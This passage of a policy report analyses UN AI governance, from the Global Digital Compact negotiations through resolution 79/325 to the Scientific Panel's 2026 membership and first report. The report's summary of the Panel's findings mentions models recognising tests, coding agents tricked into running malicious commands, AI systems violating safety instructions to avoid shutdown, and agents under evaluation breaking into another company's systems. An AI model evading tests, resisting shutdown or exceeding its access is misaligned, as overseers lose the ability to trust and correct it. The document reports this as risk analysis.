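| Global fund | A request for voluntary financing options that consider the fund | Weakened |
| Data framework | A working group to discuss data governance, under the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development | Weakened |
| AI office | A request for a proposal on an office to coordinate UN digital work, built from the technology envoy's existing office | Broadened, with no specific AI mandate |

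The two proposals that governments kept, the panel and the dialogue, needed little from the host states at that stage. The Assembly can create both under its own powers, whereas a fund needs donors. Governments also deferred the rules for the panel and the dialogue, so each could still hope for favourable ones. Even the office, an administrative matter, met resistance from the United States, which told the Assembly that nothing in the Compact mandated a new UN office on AI and that it did not support the idea.

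Voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents could have been more valuable to states bearing the risks of AI than a second yearly meeting. The Compact did not prevent governments from restoring incident sharing in 2025, but supporters would have to argue for it again.

### What the Group of 77 sought and won

The G77, for which Uganda spoke in 2024, welcomed the early texts. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (29 February 2024) thanked the co-facilitators for "balanced elements". In May, the G77 noted that the co-facilitators had included several of its key points in the first revision, and said it would check whether the text reflected its main objectives.

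By July the agreement had broken down. The co-facilitators put the third revision under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects before a deadline. Several delegations objected on 16 July. The blog post *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) lists the G77, the European Union, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand among them. The list comes from a single blog, but the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), issued three days later, also reported that states had broken the silence. Its signatories complained that the third revision had not been made public, unlike the earlier drafts.

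The objections may not have been about AI, which took up about a fifth of the draft. But developing countries had reason to worry about the AI section, since the fund had just been removed from it. The South Centre (2024), a Geneva-based think tank of developing countries, argued in August that the Compact should keep inclusive AI governance and capacity-building.

The clearest gains for developing countries were in representation. The first revision called for the full and equal "participation" of all countries. The second changed this to "representation" and added "especially developing countries". It also required geographic balance on the panel, and the third revision reserved one of the two co-facilitator posts for a developing country. The G77 would be expected to want these changes, and they remained in the final text. However, they are weak evidence of influence because they required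 the host states to give up very little.

The fund is a better test because donors had something to lose. After the July objections, the fund returned to the text as a proposal for the Secretary-General to consider, with the word "voluntary" added to the financing options. If developing countries secured its return, they regained a mention of the fund but not the $100 million target or the commitment to set it up. In October, the European Union described the fund as "only one potential option".

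Other requests failed. Egypt told the Assembly it regretted that states could not agree on ambitious wording about flexibility in intellectual property rules, which would have helped developing countries build digital industries. The United States and the United Kingdom restated that technology transfer had to be voluntary and on mutually agreed terms. Although China shared their interest in access to technology, developing countries could not change the position of the states that hold much of it.

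### The vote of 22 September 2024

World leaders met in New York on 22 September to adopt the Pact for the Future and its annexes. At the start of the meeting, Russia proposed an amendment stating that the UN should not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State", wording close to Article 2(7) of the Charter, and should avoid certain duplication of effort. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela co-sponsored the amendment, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024). Russia argued that the negotiators had ignored its request for further talks and that the text favoured Western countries.

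The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, replied with a motion to take no action, under which the Assembly sets a proposal aside without voting on its content. Mexico seconded the motion and Cameroon supported it. The United Nations' *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations* gives the result as 143 in favour, 7 against (Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria) and 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote.

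The vote of 143 to 7 was on the African Group's motion, though some accounts present it as a vote on the amendment itself. A state could have sympathised with the point about sovereignty and still have supported the motion because it wanted to close the negotiations. Sudan voted against the motion, although ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision* implied that all African states were in favour by reporting that the continent's 54 nations opposed the amendment. The same report mentioned diplomats who saw the episode as a blow to Moscow, which had been building influence in Africa.

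African states helped to protect the agreement. If delegates had begun voting on Russia's wording, other governments might have reopened the points they had lost. Mexico, for example, told the Assembly that it had wanted to propose its own amendments but accepted the text as a foundation for future work. The African Group also kept Russia from claiming that it was defending the global South from Western pressure.

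Developing countries influenced procedure on the Assembly floor, but this does not show that they could change a host state's position on AI. The United States and China both wanted the Pact adopted, as did the African Group. Only seven states opposed the motion, so Russia's amendment would very probably also have failed in a vote on the amendment itself.

### What a non-binding compact can do

UN Secretary-General Guterres called the AI part of the Compact the first "truly universal agreement" on the technology's governance. That description is generous, since the Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus that year. But neither resolution had created an institution, whereas the Compact led to talks on the panel and the dialogue. These began in January 2025, and Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes them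 as carrying out the decision of September 2024. Governments could argue about membership, reporting and timing, but opposing the panel altogether meant going back on a text their leaders had accepted. A July 2025 draft also linked later negotiations on AI governance to the planned review of the Compact, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

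Expectations of this kind are most effective where the General Assembly can meet them itself, for example by adopting another resolution to set up a panel. The Assembly cannot provide compute to Malawi or make a company share safety data, so promises on those subjects depend on the continued goodwill of whoever holds the money or the models. Developing countries can quote the Compact to a reluctant donor, but it gives them no remedy if the donor declines.

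The case against the Compact is strongest on frontier risk. Its AI governance paragraphs set no safety threshold and do not require testing before a model's release or reporting of serious incidents. It comes closest to a demand on developers in the section on misinformation, which calls on companies to build safeguards into AI training and label AI-generated material. The Compact is weaker on testing than the American resolution of March 2024, which encouraged testing before deployment. The researcher Alison Gillwald thought compromises had weakened the final document, according to TechCentral, a South African news site. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, noted criticism that successive revisions had made it vaguer.

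On 7 October the United States told the UN General Assembly that, in its understanding, neither the Pact nor its annexes changed any state's legal rights or duties. In the same debate, China objected to AI governance by "a small circle or small block" and called for universally recognised rules made under UN leadership, but it made no commitment about its own developers.

Each case is right about a different part of the text. The Compact secured developing countries a place in the next negotiation, which is more than most of them had in the AI summits, but it placed no new obligations on frontier developers. Restoring the zero draft would have given its panel a mandate to warn governments of emerging dangers, but would not have required companies to give the panel the information it needed to do so.

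## How the 2025 resolution set the powers of the panel and the dialogue

The Compact committed governments to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI but left the powers of both to later talks. Those talks ran from January to August 2025 and produced General Assembly resolution 79/325. The resolution gives developing countries a share of the leadership in both bodies but gives neither body authority over the companies that build frontier AI.

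### Eight months of drafts

In November 2024 the president of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica to lead the talks, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (Spanish Foreign Ministry, 2025). The calendar in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists 12 sessions with governments and two with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Iraq delivered the G77's statements that year, and Kenya negotiated for the group.

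On 19 February, the G77 asked for a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), with government representatives in a plenary, an elected bureau, and independent scientists in working groups. It wanted the panel to be able to commission studies where research was lacking, particularly for developing countries. It also wanted the dialogue to have a separate track for governments to discuss regulation, voluntary commitments and standards, and to lead to policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks.

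On 14 March the G77 also asked for fellowships or training programmes, full transparency about funding, and a fixed venue for the dialogue, because moving it each year could make it harder for developing countries to take part. It opposed a committee to select the experts and saw no need for a high-level review of either body.

These demands would have had opposing effects on the scientists. Power to commission studies would have strengthened them, while a plenary of governments would have put them under closer political supervision, including by China and the United States. A risk-bearing state worried about frontier models had good reason to want the studies but much less to want the plenary.

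The early texts were more ambitious than the final resolution. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), issued on 28 February, proposed a panel that would assess AI's capabilities, give early warnings about fast-moving technologies and start research on gaps in capacity-building. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the zero draft of 19 March divided the panel into 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and an advisory committee of 40 elected by the Assembly.

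Revision 1, of 15 May, came closest to the G77's model. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), it provided for a Plenary on AI under the General Assembly. The Plenary would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work, and would elect half of the 20-member committee that would appoint the experts. Whenever the dialogue met in New York, its co-chairs would consult governments on an AI governance declaration for the Assembly to adopt.

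Less than three weeks later, revision 2 removed the Plenary, the committee and the declaration. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that the revision also required the panel's report to be "non-prescriptive" and no longer named the UN agencies that would provide the secretariat. In June, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported that the G77 and China said they could not support the draft. They wanted more help for developing countries in writing AI policies and laws, and a leading role for governments. By contrast, Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights in digital policy, objected that the draft already gave states too much control over appointments.

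On 17 July the two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), circulated revision 4 under a silence procedure that expired at 1 p.m. the next day. A fifth revision, dated 1 August, accompanied the UN's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025). The adopted text differs from revision 4 on appointments and on the outcome planned for 2027.

### What changed between June and August

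The table compares the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* in its second, third and fourth revisions with the text that the Assembly adopted.

| | Revision 2 (4 June) | Revision 3 (24 June) | Revision 4 (17 July) | Adopted text (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel size | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Appointment | Assembly appoints from the Secretary-General's "closed list", with due consideration to nominees of states and others | List no longer "closed"; at most two members per nationality | At most two per affiliation; no mention of state nominees | At most two per nationality or affiliation; due consideration to state nominees |
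| Non-military limit | Mentioned only as the scope of the Compact | Covers the resolution | Covers the resolution and both bodies' activities | As in revision 4 |
| Developing countries | One co-chair in each body; "capacity gaps" as a topic | Geographic balance in the Panel's founding clause; detailed wording on capacity-building | Candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development | As in revision 4, with the nationality limit restored |
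| Funding | Existing resources and voluntary contributions | Voluntary contributions made public | As in revision 3 | As in revision 3 |
| Outcome on AI governance | A chapter in the Compact review | A separate Assembly resolution | A negotiated declaration | Consultations on common understandings |
| Future of both bodies | The Compact review "shall" cover them | The Assembly "may" decide on their continuation | As in revision 3 | As in revision 3 |

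The drafts do not show which government sought each change, but the G77's statements give some indication. The UN issued revision 3 soon after the G77 refused to support revision 2, and several of the changes favoured the group. Donors would have to make their contributions public, as the G77 had asked in March, and the compulsory review became optional. Revision 3 also expanded the phrase "capacity gaps" into a commitment to discuss access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing. The timing is some evidence of the group's influence, though none of these changes would have placed much of a burden on a host state.

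The rules for appointing experts to the panel took longer to settle. The fourth revision of the draft resolution replaced the limit on nationality with one on affiliation, so one country could have supplied many experts from different universities, subject only to the general requirement of geographic balance. It also dropped the reference to states' nominees. The final text restored both provisions. It called for due consideration of nominations from member states but, unlike revisions 2 and 3, did not mention nominations from anyone else.

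When the resolution was adopted, the G77 said it had stressed "meaningful participation in nomination processes". Iran said that selection "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States" (Rahimi-Midani, 2025, *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*). Both positions are consistent with the restored wording, but they do not establish who got it restored.

The military exclusion broadened between June and July. By revision 4 it covered everything the Panel and the Dialogue do, which raises questions about dual-use technology, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025). As under the Compact, whether the exclusion applies presumably depends on how the technology is used. The Panel could assess a model's value to criminals planning a cyberattack, but if it examined an army's use of the same model, any government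 could object that it had exceeded its mandate.

### What the Scientific Panel may do

Paragraph 1 of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gives the Panel the task of "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Panel must produce one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs when it considers them necessary. It can form working groups, consult outside experts informally and update the Assembly up to twice a year.

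The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a rule similar to the IPCC's. For example, the Panel could report that testing AI systems before release catches certain dangers and compare how countries organise such tests, but it could not recommend that governments require them.

The resolution gives the Panel no power to test a model, see a company's unpublished safety results, or require a company or government to answer its questions. Members can ask, and a developer may agree to help, but otherwise the Panel depends on what companies, academics and government institutes publish.

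This dependence particularly disadvantages countries that AI researchers rarely study. If nobody has tested a model's safeguards in Hausa or Khmer, the Panel can point out the gap but has no mandate to commission the missing study. The G77's February request would have addressed this problem directly. The early warnings proposed in the elements paper were also dropped, but the Panel can partly make up for that because it can publish a thematic brief on an urgent danger without anyone's permission.

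On independence, paragraph 2 of the adopted text requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their term. Revision 2 had only encouraged them to disclose. The adopted text does not exclude employees of AI companies or require the disclosures to be public.

### What the Global Dialogue may do

Under paragraph 4, the Dialogue is a platform for governments and others to discuss cooperation and "share best practices and lessons learned". The resolution lists seven topics:

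- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- capacity gaps
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- compatibility between national approaches
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

A government could raise frontier AI under the first or sixth topic, although the resolution does not use the word "frontier" or mention safety testing or incidents. AI companies may attend as "relevant stakeholders", but they have no duty to do so or to answer questions from governments.

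The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two normal UN working days provide about 12 hours of meeting time. If all 193 member states spoke for three minutes each, their speeches would take more than nine and a half of those hours, leaving the rest for the Panel's report, the thematic discussions and all other speakers.

The two co-chairs choose the main topics, which gives the co-chair from a developing country a direct part in setting the agenda. They also write a summary afterwards, which the resolution does not require governments to approve. The summary can therefore include criticism that governments negotiating by consensus would remove, whether of a host state or a company. But a government that dislikes the summary can also say it never agreed to it.

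### What developing countries obtained

The Panel elects one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the president of the General Assembly appoints the Dialogue's co-chairs on the same basis. The Secretary-General must seek geographical and gender balance when proposing the Panel's members and consider candidates from developing countries.

The limit of two members per nationality means that the 40 members must come from at least 20 countries, and that American and Chinese nationals can together hold at most four seats. Rahimi-Midani warns that the Panel's membership limits could exclude leading experts, particularly people with two nationalities or overlapping affiliations. But without the nationality limit, Americans and Chinese could easily have held many more seats, because AI research is concentrated in their two countries.

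The other guarantees are looser. The resolution sets no number for "geographical balance" and does not define a developing country. China presents itself as one, so the text would not prevent a Chinese expert from taking the co-chair's post reserved for a developing country. A Kenyan employed by an American AI company would count as Kenyan under the nationality limit, although no more than two employees of that company could serve on the panel.

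Paragraph 9 encourages UN agencies to use the work of the panel and the dialogue in their capacity-building, within their existing mandates and budgets. Under paragraphs 10 and 11, the secretariat relies on existing resources, and travel support depends on voluntary donors.

| What the G77 requested in February and March | What the resolution contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A plenary of government representatives in the Panel | Up to two exchanges a year between the Assembly and the Panel's co-chairs | Mostly refused |
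| No selection committee | The Secretary-General proposes members and the Assembly appoints them | Granted |
| Power to commission studies | Synthesis of existing research | Refused |
| Annual reports, quarterly digests and special reports | An annual report, with thematic briefs at the Panel's discretion | Partly granted |
| Fellowships or training through the Panel | No such programme | Refused |
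| Full transparency about funding | Publication of voluntary contributions | Largely granted |
| A fixed venue for the Dialogue | Alternation between Geneva and New York | Refused |
| Policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks | Co-chairs' summaries, then consultations on common understandings | Weakened |
| No high-level review | An optional decision during the Compact review | Partly granted |

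The G77 did best on procedure and transparency. Its requests failed when they would have required new money or given the Panel or the Dialogue a stronger role in shaping policy.

### What governments can decide in 2027

The resolution schedules talks between governments on the substance of AI governance only in paragraph 8. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, must hold consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". The agreed text would then feed into the review of the Compact and "further discussions".

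Governments had considered stronger options. Revision 3 provided for a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance, which CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) says was contentious. Revision 4 replaced this with a declaration that the co-facilitators of the Compact review would negotiate. The final text replaced the negotiations with consultations and did not specify what form the result would take. "Priority areas" could mean shared aims or just a list of subjects. The co-chairs have to seek an agreement, but no government has to accept one. If agreement means consensus, the United States or China could block any reference to frontier developers.

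Revision 4 would also have opened the declaration to "the endorsement of all relevant stakeholders", including AI companies. Governments outside the AI summits could then have cited the declaration to any company that had signed it. The adopted version asks the co-chairs to take stakeholders' contributions into account but includes nothing for companies to sign.

Even so, paragraph 8 gives risk-bearing states a chance to influence the priority areas. Every member state can take part in the consultations, whereas most had no place in the talks at Bletchley or Seoul. A government could propose incident reporting or pre-release testing as a priority area. If the others agreed, a host state would find it harder to argue later that the subject did not belong at the UN.

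Paragraph 12 allows the Assembly to consider and decide on the "continuation of the terms of reference" of both bodies during the Compact review, at its 82nd session. The UN schedules the review for 2027, while Chatham House expects it in 2028. Both dates are possible because the session opens in September 2027 and runs for a year. The Panel's first members, appointed in February 2026 for three years, would still be in office.

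The resolution sets no expiry date, so both bodies would presumably continue if the Assembly took no decision. The Assembly could also close them, narrow their mandates or add powers that governments left out in 2025. Developing countries have enough votes to strengthen the mandates without the host states' consent. But in the 2025 talks, the G77 focused on keeping the two bodies in existence. In March it opposed a review, and in August it listed the bodies' continuity among its priorities.

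### The adoption and the price of consensus

UN General Assembly records show that the Assembly's president submitted the draft resolution and that the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* instead describes the text as sponsored by the United States and co-sponsored by 123 countries, apparently confusing it with resolution 78/265 of March 2024.

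Speaking for the G77 and China, Iraq joined the consensus and called the text a balanced foundation for cooperation, but said the group's "considerable flexibility" should not "be misconstrued as a willingness to compromise on our core priorities". The G77 put capacity-building first among these priorities and also mentioned nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and the continuity of both bodies. The remark about flexibility suggests that the group had conceded more than it wanted and intended to return to these subjects. At the Dialogue's launch a month later, the G77 asked for "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes".

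According to a UN press release, Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the consensus showed that the UN remained relevant. It added that the EU had consistently prioritised the Panel's scientific independence and the participation of non-governmental groups in the Dialogue. Rahimi-Midani reports that the United States called for the meaningful participation of women and girls, and that China promoted its action plan and its proposal for a new AI cooperation organisation.

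Supporters regard the consensus as an achievement in itself. Mishra and Manger (2025) argue in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* that the Dialogue puts more than 100 largely excluded countries on an equal footing with the rest. They also credit the resolution with unusually explicit mandates, timelines and outputs. Manger works on UN AI governance at the German foreign ministry, though she wrote in a personal capacity. Their description of the mandates is fair, but explicit mandates can still be narrow.

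Chatham House called the new arrangements "a symbolic triumph" but "mostly powerless". It pointed to uncertain funding, US-Chinese rivalry and the lack of enforcement. It also questioned whether the panel and the dialogue could warn of an approaching AI catastrophe or broker a response. It still preferred imperfect cooperation to none and thought non-binding norms could be powerful.

Adopting the resolution by consensus did little to commit the United States, although the usual argument for consensus is that it keeps reluctant states committed. At the same meeting, the United States called for a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States and was the only country to vote against it, so it was willing to stand alone but chose not to on AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) records that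 four weeks later the United States rejected the AI initiative in the Security Council, and that the next day it stayed away from the Dialogue's launch. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, dismissed "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

To reach consensus, developing countries gave up several things the Assembly could have approved, including commissioned studies, explicit early warnings and a separate resolution on AI governance. They did not give up a power to inspect AI companies, since the Assembly had none to grant. The studies would have needed money, but the other two required little beyond votes. Forcing a vote in August might have secured them but provoked immediate American opposition. That opposition came within a month anyway, so the concessions gained little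 from the United States, although the governments that made them could not have been sure of this at the time.

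## The Scientific Panel and its first report, 2026

Resolution 79/325 set the size of the Scientific Panel at 40 members and left their selection to the Secretary-General and the General Assembly, who filled the seats by February 2026. The Panel published a preliminary report in July and a brief on AI agents in September. The membership list and these two documents allow a first test of whether experts from developing countries change what the Panel tells governments.

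### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

Experts applied through an open call between 25 September and 31 October 2025. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the UN received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO reviewed the candidates.

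The reviewers looked for outstanding expertise and an interdisciplinary perspective, as well as the balance that the resolution requires. The UN's account gives no weights for these criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how often a government's backing decided between two candidates.

Guterres submitted a single list of 40 candidates, 19 women and 21 men, to the Assembly, which appointed all of them on 12 February 2026 for terms ending on 11 February 2029. On 3 March the members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

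### Passports and workplaces

The United Nations lists panel members of 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most the resolution allows. The table compares the regional groups' seats with their shares of UN member states and of world population, using rounded UN population estimates for 2025.

| UN regional group | Panel members | Share of Panel | Share of member states | Share of world population |
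|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 8 | 20% | 28% | 19% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% | 57% |
| Eastern European | 3 | 7.5% | 12% | 4% |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% | 8% |
| Western European and Others | 15 | 37.5% | 15% | 12% |

The Western group has two and a half times as many seats as its share of member states would give it. Africa's share of seats is slightly above its share of the world's people but below its share of member states. Asia-Pacific's share of seats is far below its share of the world's people, partly because of the nationality limit. China and India have over a third of the world's people but could hold at most four seats between them, and they hold three.

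Seventeen members are nationals of G77 countries other than China: Brazil, Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Chile, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Senegal, Singapore, South Africa, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. They make up 42.5 per cent of the Panel, while the G77 countries excluding China make up about 68 per cent of UN member states and 62 per cent of world population. China's two members bring the total to 19, one short of half the Panel.

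In 2024, the Advisory Body found that 118 states were not part of any of the seven AI governance initiatives it examined. Seven of the 17 experts come from those states: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Ethiopia, Iran, Pakistan, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Uganda. They do not speak for their governments, but the Panel has drawn members from countries that the AI summits of 2023 and 2024 did not reach.

Members' nationalities do not always match where they have worked. At least six of the 17 have made their careers at universities in North America or Europe. Rita Orji of Nigeria has worked at Dalhousie University in Canada, Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso at the University of Luxembourg, and Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt at ETH Zurich. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal, Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Hoda Heidari of Iran have held posts at American universities. Others have worked in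 their own countries, such as Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende at Makerere University in Uganda and Vukosi Marivate at the University of Pretoria in South Africa.

Researchers who emigrated may know both developing and developed countries well and have better access to large models and the people who build them. But they don't depend on a developing country's research budget, computing facilities or regulators. Counting members by nationality therefore overstates how many currently work under those conditions.

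Members' employers matter too. When the Panel's co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June, the European Union noted that many members had affiliations with major technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes, and asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members' disclosures to the UN need not be public.

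### The vote of 12 February 2026

Governments would normally approve such a list without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

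The American representative cited sovereignty in registering a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted". She called both the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition this century.

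The objection came less than six months after the United States let the resolution creating both bodies pass by consensus. It also treats the Panel as a regulator, although the Panel can only summarise research and may not prescribe policy. The argument about competence is also weak, because Article 1 of the UN Charter lists cooperation on economic and social problems among the UN's purposes. The remark about strategic competition is more revealing, because a government that regards frontier AI as a source of national power may object to any international process that could build support for restraint, even one with no authority to impose it.

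Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. Because the Assembly was voting on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not oppose one name without opposing the other 39.

Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted the vote and repeated the group's call for international frameworks that include developing countries fairly. China wanted the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue", and Iran said the voice of developing countries must be heard. The European Union, in a statement joined by 15 other countries, stressed scientific excellence and independence. The United Kingdom asked the Panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements,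 and to publish those procedures. Mexico welcomed the list's balance and regretted that anyone had requested a vote on it.

Guterres said that the Panel would let all states "engage on an equal footing" regardless of technological capacity, according to AP (2026). Yet 72 of the 193 member states cast no vote on its appointment, an unusually high number. Between 144 and 178 states took part in the March 2026 votes listed in a Swiss foreign ministry table, *Abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 80 UNO GV* (FDFA, 2026), compared with 121 in the vote on the Panel.

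The UN's summary names the four states that voted against or abstained, but not the 72 that did not vote. Most of the 72 were probably developing countries. About 60 UN members are outside the G77, and the European Union's statement covered 41 of them. If all 41 voted, as the United States did and the United Kingdom and Mexico presumably did, then fewer than 20 of the 72 were from outside the G77 and more than 50 were members, even though the group had just spoken in the Panel's favour.

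Their absence doesn't show that they opposed the Panel. The agenda in UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026) listed the decision as one of two sets of appointments, so small missions may have expected routine business and sent nobody or had no instructions. Some governments may have preferred not to vote against the United States on the record. A few may have lost their votes over unpaid contributions to the UN budget. The low turnout did not endanger the Panel, but it made the majority against the United States smaller than the G77's size would suggest.

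### What the preliminary report finds

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than 20 weeks after it was appointed. Members divided into seven working groups of their own choosing, and any member could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. They met in person in Madrid in April. The UN secretariat provided support, but the findings did not need approval from UN officials or governments.

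The Panel reports rapid progress in AI capabilities. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be difficult for general-purpose models, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. AI agents are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human supervision. The length of certain software tasks that leading agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.

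Safeguards have not kept up. Frontier developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set the thresholds themselves, without outside verification. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. In one study, attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. The Panel notes that AI has no standard independent assessment like those for medicines and aircraft, so confidence in a model's safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

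The Panel warns that people could lose control of AI systems. It finds that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have already violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel thinks the risk grows as companies give agents more freedom to act and use AI to develop further AI, but it does not estimate the probability of disaster.

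The Panel reports concentration in the supply chain as well as in models and compute. One company has at least 80 per cent of the world market at each of several stages. These companies include ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, TSMC, which makes the chips, and Nvidia, which designs them. Private firms developed 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025. The Panel also expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models, and notes that a supplier able to withdraw compute has coercive power. Governments that depend on foreign models would have to plan for both risks.

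The report's material on developing countries is among its most concrete. Of the more than 7,000 languages in use worldwide, over 1,000 have the data and other foundations needed for AI, but developers build and test models for only a small fraction. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". AI has also brought benefits. It has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease, but it prevented blindness only because an existing care network treated the patients it identified.

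Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to the Panel. The possible remedies it mentions are regional safety institutes, secondments of technical staff to regulators, cheaper access to models, and coalitions of countries that pool data, money and computing power. It adds that the Secretary-General's proposed global fund "may help".

The Panel, citing UNCTAD, states that 118 countries take no part in major AI governance discussions, but this figure needs correction. It appears to be the Advisory Body's 2024 count, which left out the UN's own initiatives and would now be about 87.

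### Disagreement, gaps and the limits of "non-prescriptive"

The preliminary report represents a broad consensus, though no member had to endorse every point. Ressa told the Assembly that agreement across national lines had been "remarkably easy" on most issues. But she said that 40 scientists who must agree will "build toward the center", and that the result would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A government should therefore treat the findings on frontier risk as a minimum that this group could accept. The report contains no dissenting opinions, so a government cannot tell how much further individual members would have gone.

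Where researchers disagree, the Panel usually sets out their results side by side. It cites American data showing a relative fall of about 15 per cent in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect. It also cites economic forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent in ten years to a tenfold rise in output. This represents the research fairly but does not help officials decide which estimate to plan for. The IPCC attaches standard levels of confidence to its main findings, and similar ratings would be useful in the Panel's full report.

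Open-weight models, whose trained files anyone can download and modify, present developing countries with a trade-off. The Panel says that such models let local developers adapt AI to their needs and keep sensitive data at home, and that the producer cannot revoke access. It also says that users can remove the safeguards and that the producer has almost no means of preventing misuse. A country may want open models for its hospitals and still be poorly equipped to deal with criminals who use the same models. The Panel leaves governments to weigh these benefits and risks.

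The Panel's mandate requires it to avoid making recommendations, but two statements in its first report come close. The Panel writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and it calls a UN platform for dialogue with developers "one promising option". It does not propose a specific duty to test models before release, or say who should enforce one.

The G77 had wanted more from the report. At the June briefing, 12 days before publication, Uruguay asked on the group's behalf what concrete recommendations the Panel was considering on access, financing, technology transfer and intellectual property. This was probably too late to change the text, and asking for recommendations conflicted with the ban on prescriptive reports, which the G77 had accepted in 2025. The published report offers options for access and mentions financing, but has little on technology transfer or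 on intellectual property as a barrier.

The Panel reached no confident conclusion on several subjects, including AI's effect on growth and jobs, how much it helps non-state groups make biological or chemical weapons, its harm to the environment, and whether existing governance instruments work. The first full report is due in 2027, and Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, expects it to inform the second Dialogue in New York that May.

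Governments already have enough information to act on some of the other findings. At the launch, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). That is true of the general warning, but a ministry without technical staff would still not know whether the model its hospitals use is safe in the local language.

### The brief on AI agents

In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced plans for briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Its first brief, published on 21 September as an advance unedited version, was on a more urgent subject. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* examines how, in the summer of 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

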